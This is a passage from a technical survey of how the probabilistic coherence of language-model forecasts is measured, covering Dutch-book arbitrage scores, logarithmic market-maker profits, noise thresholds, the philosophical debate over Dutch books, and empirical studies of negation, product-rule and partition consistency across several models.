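| Event | Stated probability | *z* below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
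| *z* is from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |
| *z* is from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| *z* is from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |

The two purchases cost 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611, and the sale brings in 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. If *z* falls in one of the middle ranges, the bettor collects a third on one part and pays a third on the whole. If *z* falls anywhere else, none of the bets pays. The bettor therefore keeps about 0.011 in all four cases.

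### The profit as a distance

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. If each event *i* happened with the probability *qᵢ* given by some coherent forecast, the bettor's average profit would be Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*). The guaranteed profit cannot exceed this average. Since the absolute stakes sum to at most 1, the average cannot exceed the largest single difference between *qᵢ* and *pᵢ*. Every coherent forecast therefore sets an upper limit on the guaranteed profit, and the nearest coherent forecast sets the lowest limit.

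Andrews and Sarkar prove that the bettor can always reach this limit. Imagine a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes and an opponent chooses the coherent forecast that determines the average profit. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the biggest difference and earns exactly that difference. The opponent will therefore choose the forecast whose biggest difference is smallest. If the bettor chooses first, the opponent picks whichever atom is worst for the bettor, and the result is the guaranteed profit. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, shows that the order makes no difference here, so

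arbitrage profit = min over coherent *q* of maxᵢ |*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*|.

This is the largest change to any single probability when moving to the nearest coherent forecast. In the stock example, the probabilities of the parts add up to 0.0334 less than the probability of the whole. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up correctly, apart from rounding. The three changes together must close the gap, so at least one must be 0.0111 or more.

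A different limit on the stakes gives a different distance. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) limits each stake separately, so the profit equals a weighted average of the adjustments instead of the largest one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two unrelated questions and their negations, and one pair sums to 1.10 while the other sums to 1. Andrews and Sarkar's profit is 0.05, and it stays at 0.05 if the second pair also sums to 1.10. With equal weights, Kato's measure is 0.025 for one faulty pair and 0.05 for two. It therefore reflects how widespread the incoherence is, while Andrews and Sarkar's measure depends only on the largest adjustment.

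*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) limits the loss instead of the stakes. It considers bets placed before and after a model updates its predictions. With this limit on liability, the largest sure loss is D / (1 + D) of the initial wealth, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictive distributions being compared give to the same event.

### Prices that move

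Andrews and Sarkar's bettor trades at fixed prices. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, an automatic trader that changes its prices as people trade with it. Someone who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *p′* gains log *p′* − log *p* if the claim is true and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) if it is false, using natural logarithms. Moving a price from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, gains 0.47 if the claim is true and loses 0.92 if it is false. The score is again the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

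Suppose the model gives *a* to a claim and *b* to its negation. The trader moves the first price to *t* and the second to 1 − *t*. The total profit is

- 2 log *t* − log *a* − log(1 − *b*) if the claim is true, and
- 2 log(1 − *t*) − log(1 − *a*) − log *b* if it is false.

Raising *t* increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. This happens when the log-odds of *t* are halfway between those of *a* and 1 − *b*, the two probabilities that the model's answers imply for the claim. Substituting this *t* gives

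profit = −2 log( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) ).

For the answers (0.5, 0.6), the profit is −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.010. For (0.89, 0.01), it is −2 log(√0.8811 + √0.0011), or about 0.057. The first pair sums to 1.10 and the second to 0.90, so both are off by 0.1, but the profit from the second is more than five times as large.

The reason is that the market maker's payments depend on ratios between probabilities. In the first pair, the answers imply that the claim is false with a probability of 0.50 or 0.60, which are fairly similar. In the second pair, they imply 0.11 or 0.01, and insurance against the claim being false would cost eleven times as much at the first probability as at the second. In log-odds, the two answers are 0.41 apart in the first pair and 2.50 apart in the second. A measure based on plain differences would treat the two pairs as equally inconsistent, and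 Andrews and Sarkar's profit is 0.05 for both. Paleka and colleagues consider this equal treatment counter-intuitive for many purposes.

The logarithmic measure also covers conditional questions. If the condition turns out to be false, the bet is off and nobody gains or loses. For the product rule, Paleka and colleagues derive the profit

−2 log( √(*xyw*) + √((1 − *xy*)(1 − *w*)) ),

where *x* is the probability of A, *y* the probability of B given A, and *w* the probability of "A and B". With the ferry example's 0.40 for a storm, 0.20 for the ferry running given a storm and 0.15 for both, the guaranteed profit is about 0.012. Most of the other rules have no convenient formula, and Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit numerically.

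### Allowing for noise

In the strict theory, probabilities are either coherent or not. Paleka and colleagues argue that this is too harsh for practical use, because an election model that gives a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in another need not be discarded. They count a violation only when the logarithmic profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit for the pair of probabilities (0.5, 0.6).

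They also propose a *frequentist metric*, based on hypothesis testing. Imagine a forecaster who has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it *n* times, and reports the share of runs in which an event happens. Her probabilities would be slightly incoherent just by chance. An event with probability *p* would have a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is smallest when *p* is near 0 or 1. The metric compares a model's inconsistency with the chance variation in her reports. For a claim and its negation, it is

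|*a* + *b* − 1| / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues set *n* to 400 and count a violation when the inconsistency exceeds 2.58 standard errors, the usual limit for 99% confidence. This corresponds to a score of 0.129.

| Claim and negation | Sum | Arbitrage profit, total stake 1 | Arbitrage profit, logarithmic market maker | Frequentist score |
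|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 and 0.40 (ferry) | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

When the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 (the first two rows), Andrews and Sarkar's profit falls to a tenth of its value and the logarithmic profit to about a hundredth. Small fluctuations therefore hardly affect the logarithmic score.

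The thresholds are still somewhat arbitrary. The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the test is, and Paleka and colleagues do not estimate that number from the noise in any model's answers. A very repeatable model could pass despite a small, persistent incoherence, and a noisy model could fail even though its average answers are coherent.

Noise also inflates average scores, because a guaranteed profit is never negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Suppose a model always gives a negation 0.30, but gives the claim 0.65 half the time and 0.75 the other half. Its average answers, 0.70 and 0.30, are coherent. But each pair sums to 0.05 more or less than 1, so the arbitrage profit with a total stake of 1 is 0.025 every time. To measure persistent incoherence, a researcher should average the answers before computing the profit. Andrews and Sarkar note that this can never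 give a higher result than averaging the separate profits.

### What the score can and cannot reveal

The arbitrage profit depends on which questions the researcher asks. If the researcher asks only whether the ferry will run, a model can give any probability from 0 to 1 without allowing a Dutch book. With a total stake of 1, adding events can never reduce the profit, because the bettor can ignore them. A model tested on fourteen events may therefore score worse than one tested on four just because the test was more thorough. This doesn't apply to an average over many separate checks, which falls if the researcher adds checks that the model passes.

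The score also depends on how many probabilities share an error. If a claim and its negation sum to 1.10, the profit with a total stake of 1 is 0.05. If ten mutually exclusive outcomes each get 0.11, they also sum to 1.10, but the profit is only 0.01 because the bettor has to spread the stake over all ten.

A Dutch book also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.19, either one could be correct. Kato proves that, without further assumptions, the other answers in a set can never show how badly calibrated a particular answer is. The nearest coherent forecast may split the adjustment equally between the two answers, but the equal split results from the choice of distance measure and isn't evidence that they are equally wrong.

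A profit of zero does not imply accuracy, since coherent probabilities can still be wrong. It does not even imply coherence if the test covers only some of the rules. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes their tests for negations, paraphrases and the law of total probability. This forecaster would fail a test of the product rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

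A positive profit also doesn't prove bad calibration, even if we judge each type of question separately. In an example of Kato's, a model gives every true claim a probability of 1 and every false claim 0, but gives all their negations 0.5. If half the claims are true, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but each claim and its negation sum to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Calibrated answers must still be coherent on average. If the answers to many claims and their negations sum to 1.19 on average, at least one of the two sets must be miscalibrated, and we can know this before learning any of the outcomes.

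A Dutch book shows incoherence only if all the answers come from one forecaster. Two people who disagree can offer odds that guarantee a third person a profit, even if each is coherent. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model the same role in every question, since it isn't clear that its answers as a cautious insurer should agree with its answers as an optimistic investor.

### A practical fault or an epistemic one?

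Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that a rational person's credences must follow the rules of probability. The usual objection is that losing money is a practical problem, whereas the argument is supposed to show a flaw in the beliefs themselves. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, holds that the Dutch book argument is therefore unsuitable as an epistemic justification.

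According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, incoherent people can avoid a loss by refusing to bet or by never meeting a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could even reverse the bets and guarantee them a profit. People may also have good reasons to accept two bets separately but not together. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either bet, but not on both. These objections seem even stronger for a language model, which has no money to lose, and Andrews and Sarkar say that their "profits" measure incoherence and are not financial returns.

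The main reply is that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in the 1920s, wrote that an incoherent person's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the stock example, a pair of bets, one on each of the two smaller ranges, pays the same in every outcome as a single bet on the combined range. The model's answers value the pair at 0.7833 and the single bet at 0.8167, which is inconsistent because the payoffs are identical.

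Christensen (1996) develops this reply in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. On his account, a credence justifies regarding certain bets as fair, even if it leads no one to bet. Incoherent credences justify regarding each bet in a set as fair even though the set as a whole is certain to lose. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* brings the idea closer to logic by requiring the set to lose under every interpretation of the claims involved.

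These replies still need some link between credences and the value of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a bet's fairness depends on what a person values as well as on their credences, and on whether the values of separate bets add up. The usual calculation of a fair price also assumes that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. The encyclopedia concludes that, under idealized assumptions, a Dutch book reveals a defect in how someone evaluates options, but that incoherent credences aren't necessarily irrational.

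Joyce tries to justify the rules of probability by the accuracy of beliefs rather than by bets. The same forecasts are coherent under both approaches. De Finetti also gave a second argument, based on squared errors like those in the Brier score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that it leads to the same concept of coherence as his betting argument.

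The objection matters less for measurement than for the theory of rationality. The profit in Andrews and Sarkar's measure equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, whether or not the model would ever accept a bet.

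## Betting-loss tests of model forecasts

Betting-loss tests can be run before outcomes are known, so they are useful for forecasts that may take years to check. Several groups have tested the coherence of model forecasts to compare models, look for prompt changes that affect coherence, and examine whether coherent forecasters are also accurate.

### Four early checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions but did not yet use betting losses. Three of their four checks concerned probabilities. They tested complementarity, whether paraphrases of a question got the same answer, and whether the probabilities for two events satisfied Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), where both sides equal P(A and B). The fourth check asked for quantities in a series of years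 from 2025 to 2040, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest, which cannot fall over time.

Each violation got a score from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues called it strong if the score was above 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
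| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing failures as models improve. However, the four scores are not comparable. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to a total that differs from 1 by 0.2. This choice of scale partly explains GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule.

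The researchers asked identical questions four times and found that variation between the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase test, so it was not the main cause. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose to 17.3% and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

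### Ten checks in a common unit

Paleka and colleagues replaced these separate scales with the profit from a logarithmic market maker and extended the four checks to ten. They started with yes/no questions that were settled by August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. The answer to a question based on a news report is usually "yes", so the researchers also had a model change the people or organizations involved to produce more questions whose answer was "no".

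GPT-4o then turned the questions into logically related groups. For example, from questions about events A and B, it could write a third about both happening and a fourth about at least one happening. Combining questions at random gives odd results, such as a question about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other and the researchers kept the highest-rated combinations. Another model call rejected any group that broke its intended rule, such as one whose supposed negation did not cover every remaining outcome. Without this step, a coherent forecaster could fail a check because a question was badly written.

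The forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, with and without chain-of-thought prompts. Each answered every question in a separate query. Most answered 500 groups of questions per check, but o1-preview answered only 50 because of its cost.

For each check, the table gives the share of forecasting-site groups on which o1-mini's forecasts allowed a profit of at least 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues count as a violation. It also gives the correlation across forecasters between average profit on the check and Brier score. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

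| Rule checked | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get equal probabilities | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
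| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Product rule for two events | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Average over all checks | not given | 0.62 | 0.49 |

OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models available at the time, yet it often broke each of the rules. It did best on implied claims and conjunctions, where a range of answers is acceptable.

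Scores on the product rule check correlated most strongly with accuracy. Scores on the negation check correlated fairly well with accuracy on questions from the forecasting sites, but on news questions the forecasters that did better on negation tended to be slightly less accurate. The law of total probability had correlations close to zero even though it uses conditional questions, as the product rule does, so including such questions does not guarantee a useful check. The correlations for the average over all checks were higher on the frequentist metric, at 0.85 and 0.66.

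These correlations are based on a small set of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. With ten checks, two sets of questions and two metrics, some high correlations would appear by chance. The result for the two-event product rule is less likely to be chance, because its correlation was at least 0.69 in all four combinations of question set and metric.

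Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 groups of questions that will not be settled until 2028.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on events whose logical relations are certain. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each one, a model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. It then had to give a probability for the next day's return.

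The four ranges of returns described earlier, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, can be combined into fourteen events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Because the events are built from the same ranges, there is no doubt about whether one is the negation of another. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about each event in a separate session, as if the question came from a different user, and required answers to four decimal places. They then calculated the arbitrage profit against all fourteen answers, with a total stake of 1.

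They sent 365,100 queries to fifteen models. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a mean profit of 0.0021. A bettor could still guarantee a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199. The profit equals the largest adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent forecast, so at least one of Mistral's fourteen probabilities typically had to move by about 20 percentage points.

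Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score. The rankings by profit and by Brier score were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range mainly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the history and always gave the fourteen events their bell-curve probabilities would expect to score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. A forecaster can do little better than that, so even a large difference in general forecasting ability might barely change the scores.

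### Changing the prompt

The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose because it seemed especially coherent in early trials. A tenfold increase in its profit, to about 0.02, would still leave it at only a tenth of Mistral's. The effects could differ in other models.

Some experiments added *joint events*, which combine two stocks or several days. When the model saw the histories of two stocks, adding questions about both stocks at once raised the mean profit by 0.0024, slightly more than the original profit. Adding questions that combined several days also raised it. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because more questions give a bettor more events to bet on. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions, four about events for one stock and four about joint events. In "linked" sets, the four joint events made up one of the single-stock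 events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. For example, the probability that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that stock A falls sharply and stock B lands in each of its four ranges. In "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different single-stock event, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days.

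Other experiments kept the fourteen next-day events and changed the prompt or the way of asking.

| Change | Effect on mean profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a headline about it from that day | Much higher |
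| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all fourteen events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

A ready-made count probably helps because it gives all fourteen sessions the same starting point, whereas a model that has to count sixty returns itself may get a different total in each session. The experiment does not establish that this caused the increase. The headline result shows that relevant information can also hurt coherence. The model received the same headline in all fourteen sessions but may have applied it differently to each event.

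The irrelevant remarks came in a note from the person requesting the forecast. "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the profit, as did remarks about having had coffee, being scared about the stock or having savings in the company. The largest increases came from an optimistic remark and from a note whose writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A small shift towards 70% in each answer would be enough to create a profit. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 0.16 and its complement 0.84. If each answer moves a tenth of the way towards 0.70, they become 0.214 and 0.826, which sum to 1.04 and allow a profit of 0.02. The model may reasonably give a user's hunch some weight, but the same hunch cannot make both an event and its complement more likely.

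Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. Most of its incoherence therefore persisted across repeats.

When all fourteen events appeared in one query, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. The model can therefore produce coherent probabilities for these events when asked about them together, but it doesn't produce the same set when asked about them one at a time. Ordinary users rarely list every related event, so this offers them little protection against incoherent answers.

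Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. Mean profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure.

### Questions from prediction markets

Stock returns are a clean but narrow test. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, examined a more typical forecasting system, in which GPT-5.1 searches the web before it answers. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about subjects such as elections, sport and the economy. Their test set had 243 questions from prediction markets, where people trade bets on events, and 1,344 based on public datasets, all released between May and July 2026.

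Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation for each question and, where possible, a full set of alternative outcomes and a series of claims in which each implies the next. A second model checked the results, and the researchers found no errors in a sample of 150 groups it had approved. GPT-5.1 then researched and answered every question separately.

The inconsistencies were large. Yuan and colleagues report the squared difference between each sum and 1. For a claim and its negation, the square root of the average squared difference was about 0.28 on market questions and 0.13 on dataset questions. For partitions with three or more outcomes, it was about 0.35 on market questions and 0.57 on dataset questions. Squaring gives extra weight to the worst cases, so most sums were probably closer to 1 than these figures imply.

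Unlike the stock experiment, this one had a lot of noise. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76% for negations but only 21% for partitions. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes 90% of the error due to noise, which implies that noise caused about 85% of the negation error but only about a quarter of the partition error. Some of this noise may come from the searches, since two runs can find different news. A forecaster who reads different articles before answering two questions need not give matching probabilities, so a single pair of answers from such a system is weaker evidence of incoherence than a pair from GPT-OSS-120B. Differences in search results are less likely to explain the partition error that remained after averaging.

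*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark of prediction-market events. Across 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes summed to 1, within a small tolerance, in more than 99% of the events tested. The probabilities of ordered outcomes, such as bitcoin being above $200,000 or above $220,000, were in the right order in 90% to 99.9% of comparisons.

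The way of asking probably explains much of this success. Prophet Arena gives a model the whole event and asks for a probability for each possible outcome, much as GPT-OSS-120B was asked about all fourteen stock events together. The prompt also includes current market prices, which traders tend to keep roughly coherent because they can profit from any mismatch. A model that stayed close to those prices would pass both checks without working out how the outcomes were related.

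### Does coherence indicate accuracy?

Andrews and Sarkar's correlation of 0.91 is more simply explained by more capable models being better at both coherence and forecasting than by coherence making forecasts accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that model capability accounts for part of their own result. They compared Brier scores on the two sets of questions with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that involves neither forecasting nor coherence, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The average guaranteed profit correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49.

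Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its rotated or mirrored equivalent. Letting it search eight times as many continuations makes it a stronger player, and also reduced these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Part of the link is also simple arithmetic. The true probabilities must be coherent, so a guaranteed profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the fourteen answers is wrong by 0.199 or more. This error alone adds 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, to the expected Brier score. The best and worst models differed by only 0.019, so a large incoherence accounts for a noticeable part of the range. Memory could also add to the correlation, because some models had training data from after the test dates, and a model that remembered the returns would score well on both measures.

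There is only weak evidence that making forecasts coherent improves their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove arbitrage, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, the Brier score on the original questions improved by only 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed all the inconsistencies, but its Brier score got 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%, even though many inconsistencies remained.

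Yuan and colleagues also trained a smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading the reasoning behind several related forecasts. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% when training penalized inconsistency and by 9.7% when it did not, a difference well within chance. The penalty made the forecasts much more coherent but no more accurate. Access to the reasoning mattered far more for accuracy, and the improvement fell to 2.7% when the model did not have it.

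Coherence is also a poor guide to accuracy once nearly every model passes the coherence tests. In Yang and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coherence score for mutually exclusive outcomes and the worst Brier score, 0.303. The models differed too little in coherence for it to mean much, but their accuracy still varied widely. Extreme confidence can also produce coherence without accuracy. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) used the same betting measure on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and warns that near-zero incoherence in the largest came with near-maximal confidence on most questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examines a related failure in more capable models, testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for wrong answers that stay the same when the options are reordered or relabelled.

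A much larger guaranteed profit is therefore a reasonable warning when choosing between models before any outcomes are known. It is less useful for deciding which of two fairly coherent models to trust, and it does not estimate how accurate either will be. The stock experiment does not show how far the warning applies elsewhere, and Paleka and colleagues' correlations differed considerably between forecasting-site questions and news questions.

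A model's overall score can also improve while its score on one check gets worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version of the open model Qwen3-8B trained by rewarding good forecasts. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, the training reduced guaranteed profits by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunctions, but raised them by 46% on the simplest check, which compares a claim with its negation.

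## A statement and its negation

The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Checking this takes only two answers, and the rule is so simple that researchers have used it to train probes, small programs used to look for beliefs in a model's activations. If the sum is not 1, the model may be mishandling negation, but its answers may also vary when a question is repeated or reworded, or the two questions may not be exact opposites. A fair test has to separate these causes.

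### Designing a fair test

The two questions must be exact opposites and include the same background information. Li and colleagues ensured this by using classification tasks with three labels and stating the partition in every question. They asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?" because a negative question in English can sound leading. Each question also needs its own session, because a model that has just written 0.70 for a claim can answer the negation by subtracting that number from 1.

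Let *s* be the probability of "yes" to "the label is X" and *n* the probability of "yes" to "the label is not X". The main measure is

mean absolute deviation = average of |*s* + *n* − 1|.

Li and colleagues average over each item's labels first and then over the items, so every item counts equally. They also report the average of *s* + *n* − 1 without the absolute value, which shows the direction of the error. A positive average means the two answers give too much probability to "yes". Both measures are useful because deviations of +0.2 and −0.2 average to zero but have an average size of 0.2.

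To allow for repeat noise, the researcher asks each question twice and computes

noise floor = average of |(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*n*₁ − *n*₂)| / √2,

where the subscripts mark the two rounds. This estimates the deviation that a coherent model would show from noise alone. The division by √2 is there because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one noisy sum. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.60 and then 0.62, and its negation 0.45 and then 0.44. The noise for this pair is 0.01/√2, or about 0.007, which is much too small to explain sums of 1.05 and 1.06.

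Confidence can distort comparisons between models. A model whose answers are mostly close to 0 or 1 tends to have small deviations, because there is little room for small errors near those limits. Li and colleagues therefore also compared their models on only those pairs where both gave the claim a similar probability, and repeated the comparison in log-odds. They also repeated it without labels such as "contradiction", because negating them produces a double negative ("The label is not contradiction") that a model could misinterpret as meaning the opposite.

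A paraphrase control measures rewording noise by asking about the same claim in two ways. If wording adds a random error to each answer, the difference between the two paraphrases' answers and *s* + *n* − 1 each contain two such errors, so they should be about the same size. Negation causes a problem of its own only if the magnitude of *s* + *n* − 1 is clearly larger than that of the paraphrase difference. Li and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control.

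### Ten questions about each item

Their September 2026 battery had 160 items. For 100 of them, the model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one item, the premise is that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse, and the hypothesis is that screening has no impact on preventing it. Of the 100 people who labelled this item, 60 chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment". For the other 60 items, the model judges whether passages from medical research support a yes, no or inconclusive answer to a research question.

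For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked which label applied. The questions gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

They tested two models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a typed-decision model, which returns a probability for "yes" or for each listed option instead of writing text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight language model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. They read Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of a yes/no reply and from numbers the model wrote for "yes" and "no".

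| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of *s* + *n* − 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both (of 480 pairs) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both (of 480 pairs) | 1 | 196 | 10 |

In the last two rows, "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" means one below it. The noise floor for Jev was 0.013, about a fifth of its deviation. Li and colleagues measured a noise floor of 0.006 for Qwen's first-token probabilities, using 20 items, but did not measure one for the stated probabilities.

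Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions on the same questions. With first-token probabilities, a system that acts on anything above 0.5 would have rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. With stated probabilities, it would more often have accepted both. Errors above 0.1 were less common in Qwen's stated probabilities than in Jev's, but they were larger. This is partly because 70% of Qwen's stated probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95. A pair with one of each sums to exactly 1, but a pair with two answers of 0.95 sums to 1.90.

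The difference between Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities remained under the controls. On the 253 pairs where the two gave the statement similar probabilities, the mean deviation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Without the labels "contradiction" and "negative", it was 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen, so misread double negatives cannot explain Qwen's result. Qwen's first-token probabilities in fact deviated least on those two labels, by about 0.11, and most on "entailment", by 0.48. On average, Qwen gave "the label is entailment" a probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42.

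Jev was incoherent mostly when it was uncertain. Its mean deviation was 0.142 when it gave the statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the corresponding figures were 0.296 and 0.272, so confident answers were almost as incoherent as uncertain ones.

### Which questions cause the error

The partition into three labels helps show which kind of question causes the error. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the probabilities of an item's three labels must average 1/3 and those of their negations must average 2/3, whichever label is correct.

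| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev assigns single labels about 0.047 too much probability on average, which accounts for most of its 0.054 excess on negation pairs. Over three labels this error adds up to about 0.14, which is why Jev's probabilities for the three sum to 1.14. Qwen's stated probabilities have the same excess on negation pairs, but most of it comes from the negated questions.

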